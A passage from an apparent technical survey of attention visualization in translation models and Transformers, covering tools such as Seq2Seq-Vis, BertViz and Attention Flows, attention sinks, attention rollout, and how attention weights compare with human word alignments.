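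In the last case, an under-trained English-to-German model wrote "in Stuttgart in Stuttgart". The diagnosis uses the map rather than the attention lines. Small cut-outs from the map, one for each word, show that the decoder's state returned to nearly the same place after the first "in Stuttgart". A model is likely to make almost the same predictions from almost the same state, so this one repeated the phrase before moving on.

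Attention lines can also reveal repetition. Munz and colleagues look for source words linked to several translated words. This would have helped the developer little with "in Stuttgart", because the repetition is obvious from the output. The developer can find a possible reason for it in the decoder's states. Forcing a different next word avoids the repetition in a single sentence, but the developers describe this as a short-term fix and leave the general problem open.

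### Evidence that the tool is useful

Experts in machine learning and visualization met regularly during development to discuss the design and try out rough prototypes. They rejected charts of the encoder's and decoder's internal values beside each word as too noisy. Small histograms showing the closeness of each word's neighbours were also dropped, because they looked much the same everywhere and didn't help anyone form a hypothesis.

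The developers wrote all the use cases themselves and chose examples that suit the tool. Two months after the release, they counted more than 5,500 page views and 156 GitHub stars, which users give to code projects they like. The most common request was for a version that works with other software frameworks. These figures show interest in the tool, but not that it helped anyone find the cause of an error faster or more reliably. The developers report no controlled study. A useful one could give people models with known faults and compare how often they name the right stage with and without the attention panel.

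Strobelt told VentureBeat that the tool was for people who design and train models, not for those who use translations. He also said that IBM was discussing how to use it internally.

Seq2Seq-Vis influenced NMTVis, in which Munz and colleagues drew attention lines and a beam search tree in a similar way. They point out that Seq2Seq-Vis handles only single sentences and cannot retrain a model on a user's corrections. Their user study provides little evidence about Seq2Seq-Vis because the participants were exploring and correcting translations, not looking for the faulty stage of a model.

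Seq2Seq-Vis needs a modified version of OpenNMT-py, a translation toolkit, and its developers had planned to make Seq2Seq-Vis the toolkit's standard visualization. OpenNMT now describes OpenNMT-py as "no longer actively supported", and the last recorded change to the toolkit's code dates from March 2025. On the project's forum, Vincent, one of the maintainers, directed users to a successor called Eole, which can also run large language models such as Llama 3. To use Seq2Seq-Vis with Eole, a developer would have to rebuild the connections through which the tool reads the model's vectors, search tree and attention weights and lets the user change them.

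## Transformers with many heads and layers

A Transformer computes a separate table of attention weights for every head in every layer. BERT-Large, a language model from 2018, has 24 layers of 16 heads, so one input produces 384 drawings. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 126 layers of 128 heads, or 16,128 drawings. These models also compare a text with itself, so each drawing has the same words on both sides.

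### How one head computes its weights

Each token enters a layer as a vector. A head multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ that token $i$ gives to token $j$ comes from the scaled dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key, followed by the usual softmax. The head's output for token $i$ is a weighted sum of the values:

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

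Every head has its own matrices, so heads in the same layer can produce quite different attention weights. The layer joins their outputs, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds the product to the vector that came in, a step called the residual connection. A small network then processes each position separately before the next layer starts.

In BERT every token can attend to every token, including itself. GPT-2, which writes text from left to right, lets a token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Drawing all the attention in one GPT-2 head for the nine tokens of "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy" takes 45 lines. The small version of GPT-2 has 144 heads, so drawing all of them for this fragment takes 6,480 lines.

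### Jones's overlay and BertViz

In 2017 Llion Jones built a viewer for the first Transformers and released it with Tensor2Tensor, a software library. The viewer overlays the heads of one layer in a single line drawing, with a colour for each head. Vig adapted this view to BERT and GPT-2, added two other views, and called the tool BertViz.

In the head view, the user picks a layer and one or more of its heads. One GPT-2 head links every word to the word before it, and another spreads its weight roughly evenly over the preceding words. Other heads pick out list items, verbs or acronyms.

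BERT reads a sentence pair as one sequence, with a separator token after each sentence, so a full drawing mixes lines within each sentence with lines between the two. BertViz has a filter that keeps only the lines from sentence A to sentence B. For "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat lay on the rug", this restores the kind of drawing that NLIZE makes for a premise and a hypothesis. However, the softmax covered the whole sequence, so the weights on a word's visible lines no longer sum to 1. If 0.7 of the weight from "sat" goes to its own sentence and the separators, the filtered drawing shows only the remaining 0.3.

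The second view is a grid of thumbnails with a row for each layer and a column for each head. The words are too small to read, but the shapes are recognisable. The lines form a cross-hatch in heads that link the two sentences, and a triangle in heads that put nearly all their weight on the first token. A user who wants to know how BERT compares two sentences can look for the cross-hatches and click to enlarge them.

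The third view, the neuron view, shows how a weight is computed. The user selects an attending token, and the tool displays its query, the key of every attended token, the products of their matching entries, the sum of those products, and the final weight. In an invented example, the query is $(1, 2)$ and the keys of two tokens are $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$. The products are $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 4)$, which sum to 3 and 5. After division by $\sqrt{2}$ and softmax, the weights are 0.20 and 0.80. The products show that the second token's larger weight comes from the second entry, since the first entry favours the first token.

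Vig used this view on a GPT-2 head whose attention weights decrease with distance. The queries were almost the same for every token except the first, so the weights hardly depended on the words, and a few vector entries seemed to cause most of the decrease. He suggested that changing those entries could make the head cover a longer or shorter stretch of text, but he didn't test this.

### The doctor and the nurse

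Vig's best-known example concerns gender bias. He had GPT-2 continue the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He". After "She", it generated "said, 'I'm not sure what you're talking about.'", which suggests the nurse is answering. After "He", it generated "asked her if she ever had a heart attack", which suggests the doctor is still talking.

One head appeared to link pronouns to the people they refer to. In its drawing, "She" had a strong line to "nurse", while "He" had more weight on "doctor". In *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, an earlier paper about the tool, Vig (2019) concluded that the model is "heavily influenced by its perception of gender associated with words". He later described the head more cautiously, as a source of potential bias.

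The lines match the two continuations, but this doesn't show that the head caused them. Vig chose one head out of 144 because its pattern looked right, and he didn't change its weights to see whether the text changed. Other heads could have had the same effect. Even if this head mattered, it computes its weights from vectors that earlier parts of the model have already shaped, so the association between nurses and women could have come from those parts.

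A year later, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, ran the missing kind of test on other sentences, such as one beginning "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, while "was screaming" suggests the farmer. The researchers measured the ratio of the two continuations' probabilities. They then ran the same sentence with "he", copied a head's attention weights from that run into the "she" run, and measured the ratio again.

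The head that Vig picked out by eye was among the three with the largest effect. Most heads had little effect, and changing 10 selected heads out of the 144 had as much effect as changing them all. These results are good evidence that Vig's head helps GPT-2 connect pronouns to stereotyped occupations, although Vig and colleagues didn't test the doctor-and-nurse sentence itself.

It is still doubtful that the head is the source of the bias. In a separate experiment with prompts such as "The nurse said that", the researchers changed individual entries of the model's vectors. Changes to the word vectors and the first layer had the strongest effects, and these come before the middle layers, where the important heads are. The two experiments used different prompts, so their results can't be combined directly, but they fit the explanation that the bias enters with the word vectors and the heads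 pass it on.

### Lines to the first token and to separators

BertViz often shows triangles, formed by lines from many tokens converging on the first one. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found that 57% of the attention in GPT-2 small went to the first token of the sentence, and over 97% in some heads. Other tokens seemed to attend to it by default when the sentence had nothing relevant to that head. Vig and Belinkov called this null attention and left it out of their analysis. Researchers now call the tokens that receive it attention sinks.

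In BERT, heads seem to attend to the separator token when their usual pattern doesn't apply. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found that separators got over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. The separator occurs twice in an input of 128 tokens, so evenly spread attention would give it about 1/64. In one head, direct objects attend to their verbs, while most words that aren't nouns attend to the separator. Clark and colleagues also found that, from layer 5 on, small changes in the attention weights on separators hardly affected BERT's prediction error.

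A thick line can have so little effect because a head multiplies each weight by a value vector, which may be very short. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined a head in the language model Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start token, a marker at the beginning of every input. The start token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head adds almost nothing unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

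The weight on a sink still matters in one way. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the first token's value vector as zero, which allows the head's output to be written as

$$o_i \approx (1 - \alpha_{i1}) \sum_{j \geq 2} \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1 - \alpha_{i1}} v_j$$

The sum is what the head would output without the first token, and the factor in front scales that output. Suppose "She" gives a weight of 0.90 to the first token, 0.08 to "nurse" and 0.02 to "doctor". If the designer hides the first token and rescales the rest, the line to "nurse" gets a weight of 0.8 and the head seems to have a clear preference. The drawing would look the same for a head that gave 0.8 to "nurse", 0.2 to "doctor" and nothing to the first token, but that head's output would be ten times as large. If the designer keeps the first token, the lines to "nurse" and "doctor" are both too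 thin to compare. Scaling every line by the length of its value vector would help.

Hiding the sink may also remove something useful. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent analysis that found sinks hold structured information about the whole input and influence the model's output.

### Why sinks form, and how large they are

The usual explanation is that the weights have to sum to 1 even when no token is relevant, which also explained the stray line from "taking" in NLIZE. In a left-to-right model, the first token is a convenient place for the surplus weight because every later token can attend to it and, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, attention never changes the first token's vector.

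Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they stop the model from mixing its tokens too much. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if they removed the start token. The wider spread may be partly because removing the token damages the model. In small models they trained with a fixed start token, removing it raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.69 to 7.56.

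Their other evidence doesn't have this problem. Models trained on texts of only 128 tokens developed practically no sinks, and those trained on longer texts developed more. Larger models also had more. The first token got an average weight of at least 0.8 in 46% of heads in the smallest Llama 3.1 model, 73% in the middle one and 78% in the largest. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models.

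Sinks don't seem to be necessary, though. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) suppressed them without making a model worse at predicting text. They found that sinks mainly adjust the output of individual heads and push some heads towards nearby words.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave every head a gate that multiplies the head's output by learned values between 0 and 1, which depend on the current token. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. The gated models also predicted text slightly better. Heads apparently need a way to switch off, which the sink provides when there is no gate.

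Later results with gates are mixed. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), gating reduced the weight on the sink by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4 but mostly left the sink in the same place. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), Rizwan, Salam and Uddin didn't see the published effect, but their models had about a million parameters and may have been too small. They report that companies already use gated attention in production models and that Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, includes it.

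Another remedy is to give surplus attention a position that corresponds to no token. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) adds such a "phantom" position. In a model with 124 million parameters, the first token's share of attention fell from 6.0% to 0.5%, and the weight moved to the phantom. Vig had suggested a dedicated null position in 2019 because it would separate this default attention from real attention to the first word. A drawing of such a model can leave out the phantom without hiding any lines between words, but it should still print the phantom's weight so that readers can see how active the head is.

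### Words mixed by earlier layers

The other obstacle is that a line in the upper layers leads to a vector that combines information from several words. After one layer, the vector at "nurse" includes information from the words that "nurse" attended to. After several layers, it may include information from most of the sentence. Encoder vectors in older translation models also combined information from several words, but that mixing took place before the only table of weights, while a Transformer mixes again after every table.

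Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer model to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb must agree with "key". The attention weights differed clearly between positions only in the first couple of layers and were almost uniform above the third. The vectors in those later layers may all have held similar information, so it may have made little difference where the model attended.

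*Attention Flows*, a tool by DeRose, Wang and Berger (2020), in *Attention Flows*, deals with this by connecting the drawings of successive layers. It was designed for BERT models that classify sentence pairs, which base their answer on the final vector of a special classification token. The tool starts there and works backwards:

1. For each head in the last layer, it keeps the lines from the classification token whose weight is above a threshold that the user can change.
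2. It collects the tokens at the other end of those lines.
3. It repeats the procedure for each of these tokens in the layer before, and continues down to the first layer.

Drawing lines between the tokens of every layer would produce a stack of twelve bipartite graphs, so the tool arranges the layers in rings instead. The classification token is in the centre, and each ring further out shows the tokens from an earlier layer. Pointing at a token highlights everything that leads to it or from it. Colours show which tokens matter in the original BERT, in a version fine-tuned on the task, or in both.

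In one entailment example, the first sentence calls Doha the capital city of Qatar and the second uses the phrase "located in". When the user traces the links from "qatar" to "doha", the path runs through "capital city" only in the version of the model with further training. That version also gives more importance to "located in". Both phrases are relevant to the decision, so the extra training seems to have had a sensible effect. But DeRose and colleagues didn't test this by changing any attention weights, and the model's accuracy on this task was only 68.6%.

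A path is also weaker evidence than it looks. By default, two tokens count as connected if the weight between them passes a threshold in any of the twelve heads. Three links with weights of 0.3 each make a complete path, even though the product of the weights is only 0.027. The threshold doesn't remove lines to separators, because those lines are among the thickest.

### Multiplying the tables

Attention rollout, the method of Abnar and Zuidema, follows all paths at once and multiplies the weights along each. It first averages the heads of a layer into one table $W$. To account for the residual connection, which carries each token's own vector forward, it mixes this table with the identity matrix $I$, in which every token gives itself a weight of 1:

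$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Multiplying the adjusted tables of all layers gives the share of each original token in each final position. For two layers and the two tokens "green" and "tea", invented weights show how this works. Rows are attending tokens, and the first column is "green":

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.9 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

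$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.90 & 0.10 \\ 0.45 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.05 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$A_2 A_1 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.79 & 0.21 \\ 0.47 & 0.53 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, "tea" gives "green" a weight of only 0.1, so a drawing of that layer would show a thin line. Rollout gives "green" a share of 0.47, which is the sum of two paths' contributions. The direct path goes to "green" in the second layer and stays there in the first, contributing $0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.045$. The other stays at "tea" in the second layer and goes to "green" in the first, contributing $0.95 \times 0.45 = 0.4275$. Most of the information about "green" had already reached the position of "tea" in the first layer. The final table can be drawn as a single bipartite graph, with final positions on one side and original words on the other.

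To check the method, Abnar and Zuidema replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then compared these effects with the weights of the classification token on 2,000 test sentences. The average rank correlations were:

| Layer | Raw weights | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 |
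| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Rollout did much better than raw attention weights in every layer except the first. Both methods did badly on a sentiment task with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, where Abnar and Zuidema compared them with a gradient-based measure of importance. The last-layer correlation was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw weights.

The formula assumes that half of each vector comes from the residual connection, but nothing guarantees this. In the example, leaving out $I$ would raise the share of "green" in "tea" from 0.47 to 0.89. Rollout also leaves out value vectors, so it counts attention to a sink as information flow. If every later token put 57% of its attention on the first token in each of twelve layers, as in the GPT-2 average, rollout would attribute about 98% of each final position to the first token.

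Abnar and Zuidema warned about this bias towards early tokens in left-to-right models and recommended correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. *AtMan* (2023) tested an adapted version of rollout on a generative model that answered questions about a text. The adapted rollout's average precision in finding the relevant words was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for a method that changes the attention weights and measures the effect on the output.

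Researchers still used rollout in 2026, but they stated its limits. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to models that predict a number from a set of features, and treats the result as an approximation that doesn't track the model's actual vectors. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it on an image classifier and notes that it doesn't depend on the predicted class. For an entailment model, rollout would therefore give the same lines whether the user wanted to know why the model favoured "entailment" or why it didn't choose "contradiction".

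## Do the lines match human word alignments?

To check whether the lines in an attention drawing connect words that translate each other, researchers compare them with a gold alignment, a set of links that people have drawn between the words of a sentence and its translation. Och and Ney (2003), in *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models*, define an alignment as any set of pairs of source and target positions, so a word can have several links or none. They warn that correspondence between words is subjective. Idioms, free translations and missing function words are especially hard to link.

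Annotators can mark clear matches as sure links and ambiguous ones as possible links. Most studies of German and English use the same 508 sentence pairs from the European Parliament, with 10,534 links, 91% of them sure.

### Alignment error rate

Let $A$ be the links under test, $S$ the sure links, and $P$ the sure and possible links together. The alignment error rate is

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

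The bars mean the number of links in a set. The score gets worse when $A$ lacks a sure link or contains a link that is not in $P$. Possible links never count as errors, whether $A$ contains them or not.

In the earlier example of "the man" and "l'homme", annotators might mark the links from "l'" to "the" and from "homme" to "man" as sure, and the link from "l'" to "man" as possible, because the noun affects the form of the article. If a model's strongest lines lead from both French words to "man", one of its two links is sure and both are in $P$, so AER is $1 - 3/4$, or 25%. If the annotators had not marked the possible link, AER would be 50%.

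Researchers usually get $A$ from attention weights by keeping each target word's strongest line. A line with a weight of 0.95 then counts the same as one with 0.30, and no target word can have more than one link. Och and Ney mention the German word "übermorgen", which means "the day after tomorrow". All four English words can link to "übermorgen" in translation into English, but "übermorgen" can link to only one of them in translation into German, so the AER is at least $1 - 2/5$, or 60%. Many studies therefore train a model in each direction and merge the links, starting with those both models produce and adding some neighbouring links that only one produces.

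### Scoring the "Obama" lines

Ignoring end marks, a gold alignment for the "Obama" sentence would have three sure links: Obama to Obama, "welcomes" to "empfängt" and Netanyahu to Netanyahu. With the word pieces merged, the strongest lines from the three English words have weights of 0.72, 0.74 and 0.92, and all three match the gold links, so AER is 0%. Without merging, the gold alignment would link "Netanyahu" to all four pieces of the German name, and the model's single line to "Net@@" would raise AER to 33%.

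If every line moves one source word to the right, "Obama" leads to "empfängt", "welcomes" leads to the German "Netanyahu", and "Netanyahu" leads to the end mark. The weights are the same and the drawing is just as tidy, but no link is correct and AER is 100%. AER counts a near miss as an error, so a small systematic offset scores as badly as random lines.

A programmer could cause this offset by attaching each row of weights to the wrong target word. It also occurs in working translation models.

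### Older translation models

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the attention of six models from the University of Edinburgh with the links produced by fast-align. This is a statistical aligner, a program that learns from many translated sentences which words tend to correspond. The first column of figures shows how often the strongest line agreed with fast-align, and the second shows how much of the attention weight fell on fast-align's links:

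| Direction | Strongest line agrees | Weight on fast-align's links |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |

In Koehn and Knowles's German-to-English example, all the lines appear to be off by one position. The translations were good, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation for the shift. They had also seen a mismatch this large with other training data. *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (2019) suggests that a model can learn this pattern if the encoder passes information about a word to its neighbours. A line to the neighbour would then still lead to the right information, much as the line to "Net@@" did for the whole name.

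The other five results look good, considering that fast-align is not a gold standard. Its alignment error rate (AER) on the 508 German-English pairs is over 25%, so some of the disagreements must be fast-align's errors.

Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, used the gold links for those pairs. They trained two German-to-English models on 4.2 million sentence pairs. In one, each attention step also received the result of the previous step. That model's AER was 37%, compared with 60% for the other model and 31% for GIZA++, another statistical aligner. It also translated the same sentences better, with a BLEU score of 27.2 against 23.9.

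How well attention matched the gold links depended on the kind of word that the better model was writing:

| Target word | Weight on the gold-aligned source words |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 73% |
| Nouns | 68% |
| Adjectives | 66% |
| Verbs | 49% |
| Determiners, such as "the" | 45% |
| Pronouns | 45% |
| Particles, such as "off" | 36% |
| All words | 54% |

A mismatch didn't necessarily make the translation worse. Attention for verbs was much further from the human alignments than attention for nouns, yet the model predicted verbs better on average. The correlation between alignment mismatch and prediction error was also low for verbs. Ghader and Monz conclude that verbs need information from elsewhere in the sentence. Of the attention weight that fell outside the aligned words, 16% went to adverbs and negations, and 9% each to auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects.

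This is plausible, since a subject can help to choose the form of a verb. But the low correlation shows only that stray attention did little harm to verbs, not that it helped. Punctuation received 14% of the stray weight for verbs and 16% for nouns. It was the largest category for nouns, yet it seems unlikely to help much in choosing one. The percentages would be easier to interpret alongside each kind of word's share of an average sentence.

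More focused attention tends to match alignments better. Ghader and Monz found this for nouns. Mishra found it for mT5 in a comparison with fast-align, but did not report the size of the correlation.

### Transformers

A Transformer has no single set of lines to score. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, added up the weights of all heads in each layer of a six-layer decoder and computed AER for each layer separately. Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019), in *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models*, did much the same with averages. Their results, in per cent, were:

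| Decoder layer | Chinese to English (Li) | German to English (Li) | German to English (Garg) | English to French (Garg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.3 | 88.4 | 90.0 | 80.7 |
| 2 | 52.7 | 72.1 | 91.0 | 81.7 |
| 3 | 45.2 | 56.7 | 94.5 | 73.4 |
| 4 | 51.2 | 54.0 | 41.2 | 20.5 |
| 5 | 86.9 | 82.4 | 32.6 | 17.0 |
| 6 | 92.1 | 94.0 | 56.3 | 37.9 |

In every column the best layer is in the middle or just below the top, and a reader who drew the wrong layer would see almost no correct links. Li and colleagues also tried a crude baseline that links words that occur together unusually often in translated sentences. Its AER was 65.7% for Chinese and 53.0% for German, so in German even the best attention layer was slightly worse than this baseline.

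Results from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same test sentences. For German to English, without merging directions, the best layer had an AER of 54.0% in Li and colleagues' model. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) reports 47.7% for the best layer of its model, and Chen and colleagues report 33.3% for the second-to-last layer of theirs. The models differ in training data and settings, which evidently affect AER a lot.

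The test may also be too harsh. Gold links belong to a human translation, so researchers make the model process that translation instead of its own, and attention is less reliable on words the model didn't expect. Li and colleagues had people align 200 of their model's own Chinese-to-English translations. They didn't score attention on these, but they did score links from a method called prediction difference, which blanks out one source word at a time:

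$$R(y_i, x_j) = P(y_i \mid x) - P(y_i \mid x \text{ without } x_j)$$

The method links each target word $y_i$ to the source word whose removal most lowers $P(y_i \mid x)$, the probability of $y_i$ given the source sentence $x$ and the preceding target words. On the model's own translations, its alignment error rate (AER) was 20.4%, better than fast-align's 25.2%. On the human translations of the full test set, fast-align did better, with an AER of 36.6% compared with the method's 41.8%.

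On those human translations, prediction difference also beat the best attention layer, which had error rates of 45.2% for Chinese and 54.0% for German. Chen and colleagues found the opposite on the German sentences, with error rates of 38.1% for prediction difference and 33.3% for attention, so neither method is clearly better in general.

### Alignment errors and translation errors

Li and colleagues then tested whether the model was more likely to choose the wrong word when the link was wrong. They gave the model the correct translation up to each word and checked whether its first choice for that word was correct. For Chinese, it chose wrongly for 34.9% of the words with a correct link and 49.2% of those with a wrong one. For German, the figures were 23.6% and 35.6%. The gap was wider for words that depended mostly on the source sentence than for words that depended mostly on the target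 words already written.

These links come from prediction difference, so the result doesn't show that a wrong attention line signals a wrong word. A wrong prediction could also cause a wrong link, instead of the other way round. If the model gives the correct word a probability of only 0.02, blanking out a source word can't lower it by more than 0.02, so the choice of link depends on tiny differences.

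### Why lines and alignments diverge

Further training for translation can make the alignment worse. In a large English-to-German model that Garg and colleagues trained, the alignment error rate (AER) was lowest, at 42.7%, after five passes through the training data, and was much higher by the end of training.

The mismatch arises partly because the decoder computes its attention weights before it picks a word. It may also need context to choose the word. Koehn and Knowles give the example of a verb, whose subject and object can determine which meaning is right.

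Function words also cause mismatches, because some have no counterpart in the source. Li and colleagues give the example "Zheng He is a world famous navigator", translated from Chinese, which has no word for "a". The usual procedure links "a" to a Chinese word anyway. Prediction difference also gave it a link, to the Chinese word for "navigator". When they applied prediction difference to the English words as well, "is" mattered more for predicting "a" than any Chinese word did.

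Some attention weight goes to tokens that carry little information. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) attribute Transformers' alignment errors mainly to these tokens. They found that the model uses this attention to regulate how much the source sentence contributes compared with the target words already written. Attention sinks in language models have a similar function.

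The encoder's mixing of neighbouring words may also cause stray lines, but the evidence is weak. *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* describes Transformers without an encoder, whose decoder attends directly to the vectors of single words. Removing the encoder lowered AER only from 43% to 41% for German to English, and raised it from 43% to 46% for Chinese to English. Translation got worse in both cases. In a Finnish-to-English model, attention spread over more source words without an encoder, presumably to collect the context that the encoder would have supplied. Removing the encoder may therefore have removed one cause of stray lines but strengthened another.

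### Which word a line belongs to

Designers usually assign each step's attention weights to the word the decoder is about to output, but Chen and colleagues assign them to the word it has just received as input.

Kobayashi and colleagues show why this matters with the German phrase "ein Schüler" ("a student"). When the decoder had just received "a" and was about to write "student", the lower layers gave the most weight to "ein" and the upper layers to "Schüler". The usual convention therefore puts the lower layers' lines one word off, which probably explains much of their high AER in the table above. In Kobayashi and colleagues' models, the best layer under the usual convention was the fourth or fifth, with an AER of 47.7%. When the lines were drawn to the input word instead, the best layer was the second, with an AER of 29.8%.

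So the shift that spoiled the "Obama" drawing can correct a drawing of a Transformer's lower layers, but only when applied to the right layer. When Chen and colleagues averaged all layers for German to English, reading the attention weights one step later raised the alignment error rate (AER) from 40.9% to 54.7%.

They found a way to choose the layer without gold links. They trained a model in each direction, compared every layer of one with every layer of the other, and picked the two layers whose links agreed best. After merging directions, AER compared with GIZA++ as follows:

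| Links from | German-English | French-English | Romanian-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, output word | 28.1% | 16.0% | 30.9% |
| Attention, input word | 17.9% | 6.6% | 23.9% |
| GIZA++ | 17.8% | 6.1% | 26.0% |

An ordinary Transformer's weights can therefore give alignments about as good as a dedicated aligner's, with no change to the model, but the link for each word arrives one step late. *Accurate Online Posterior Alignments for Principled Lexically-Constrained Decoding* (2022) points out that this delay makes it harder and slower to force particular translations, such as those in a dictionary, during beam search.

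### Relevance propagation

Other repairs replace the weights with a different measure of how much each word contributed. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, used relevance propagation, which starts from a value that the network computed and traces it back to the words, one layer at a time. Suppose that a unit $v$ adds up its inputs $u$, each multiplied by a connection strength $W_{u,v}$. The share of $v$ that comes from $u$ is

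$$w_{u \to v} = \frac{W_{u,v}\, u}{\sum_{u'} W_{u',v}\, u'}$$

If two inputs contribute 6 and 4 to a value of 10, their shares are 0.6 and 0.4. To go further back, the method adds up what each unit passes on through all the units $z$ that it feeds:

$$r_{u \leftarrow v} = \sum_{z} w_{u \to z}\, r_{z \leftarrow v}$$

When the method reaches the word vectors, it adds up the relevance of all the entries in each vector to get one number per word. These numbers can be hard to interpret when contributions cancel. If two inputs contribute 6 and −5 to a value of 1, their shares are 6 and −5.

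Unlike cross-attention, the relevance method also measures the influence of target words already written. In one Chinese-to-English example, a sentence that denied any possibility of development came out as "we will talk about development". Both attention and relevance were highest for the negation "bu" ("not") when the model wrote "about" instead. Ding and colleagues suspect that the preceding words "will talk" determined the choice. In another case, a model left out the word for one of two houses of parliament. Attention was highest for the correct source word, but the end-of-sentence mark and the English word "senate" had the most relevance at the final step.

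Ding and colleagues report no alignment error rate (AER), so it is unknown whether relevance gives better alignments than attention in their model. Relevance also takes much more computation because it involves every unit in the network.

### Weighting lines by what they carry

A thick line can lead to a token that contributes very little, as with attention sinks. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measure the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, instead of the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ alone. The vector $f(x_j)$ is source token $j$'s vector after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it.

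Suppose the decoder is about to write "student" and these invented numbers apply:

| Source token | Weight | Length of transformed vector | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schüler | 0.30 | 4.0 | 1.20 |
| end mark | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

A drawing of the weights has a thicker line to the end mark than to "Schüler", but in a drawing of the products, the line to "Schüler" is more than three times as thick as the other. The real models also gave end marks large weights and short vectors, so drawing the products removed some false links.

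For German to English, measuring the vectors lowered the best layer's alignment error rate (AER) from 47.7% to 41.4% with the output word, and from 29.8% to 25.0% with the input word, averaged over five training runs. The 25.0% is better than fast-align's 28.4% but worse than GIZA++'s 21.0%. Using the input word instead of the output word reduced the error much more than measuring the vectors did, but combining the two gave the lowest error.

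When alignments used the input word, the lengths also helped to find the best layer, which was the one with the largest products. With the output word, the same rule picked a layer with an alignment error rate (AER) of 83.0%.

One limitation is that length doesn't capture direction. Two transformed vectors of equal length and opposite direction cancel when their weights are equal, but the drawing still shows two thick lines. The products for a target word also don't sum to 1, so a designer who wants lines on the same scale as attention weights has to rescale them.

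### Heads trained to align

Garg and colleagues trained one head in the last decoder layer but one to produce alignments while the rest of the model learned to translate. They added a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{t} - \frac{\lambda}{I} \sum_{i=1}^{I} \sum_{j=1}^{J} G_{ij} \log \alpha_{ij}$$

$\mathcal{L}_t$ is the usual translation loss, $I$ and $J$ are the lengths of the target and source sentences, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the head's weight. $G_{ij}$ spreads a total of 1 over the source tokens linked to target token $i$. The second term is smallest when the head puts its weight on those tokens. With $\lambda = 0.05$, this term has a small influence compared with the translation loss.

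The links in $G$ came from the attention of an ordinary Transformer or from GIZA++, so nobody had to draw them by hand. In a further version, the head received the whole target sentence, including the word it had to align. AER fell with each step:

| Links from | German-English | English-French | Romanian-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, best layer | 32.6% | 17.0% | 33.4% |
| Head trained on attention links | 25.4% | 12.6% | 30.7% |
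| The same, with the whole target sentence | 20.2% | 7.7% | 26.0% |
| The same, trained on GIZA++ links | 16.0% | 4.6% | 23.1% |
| GIZA++ | 18.9% | 5.5% | 27.0% |

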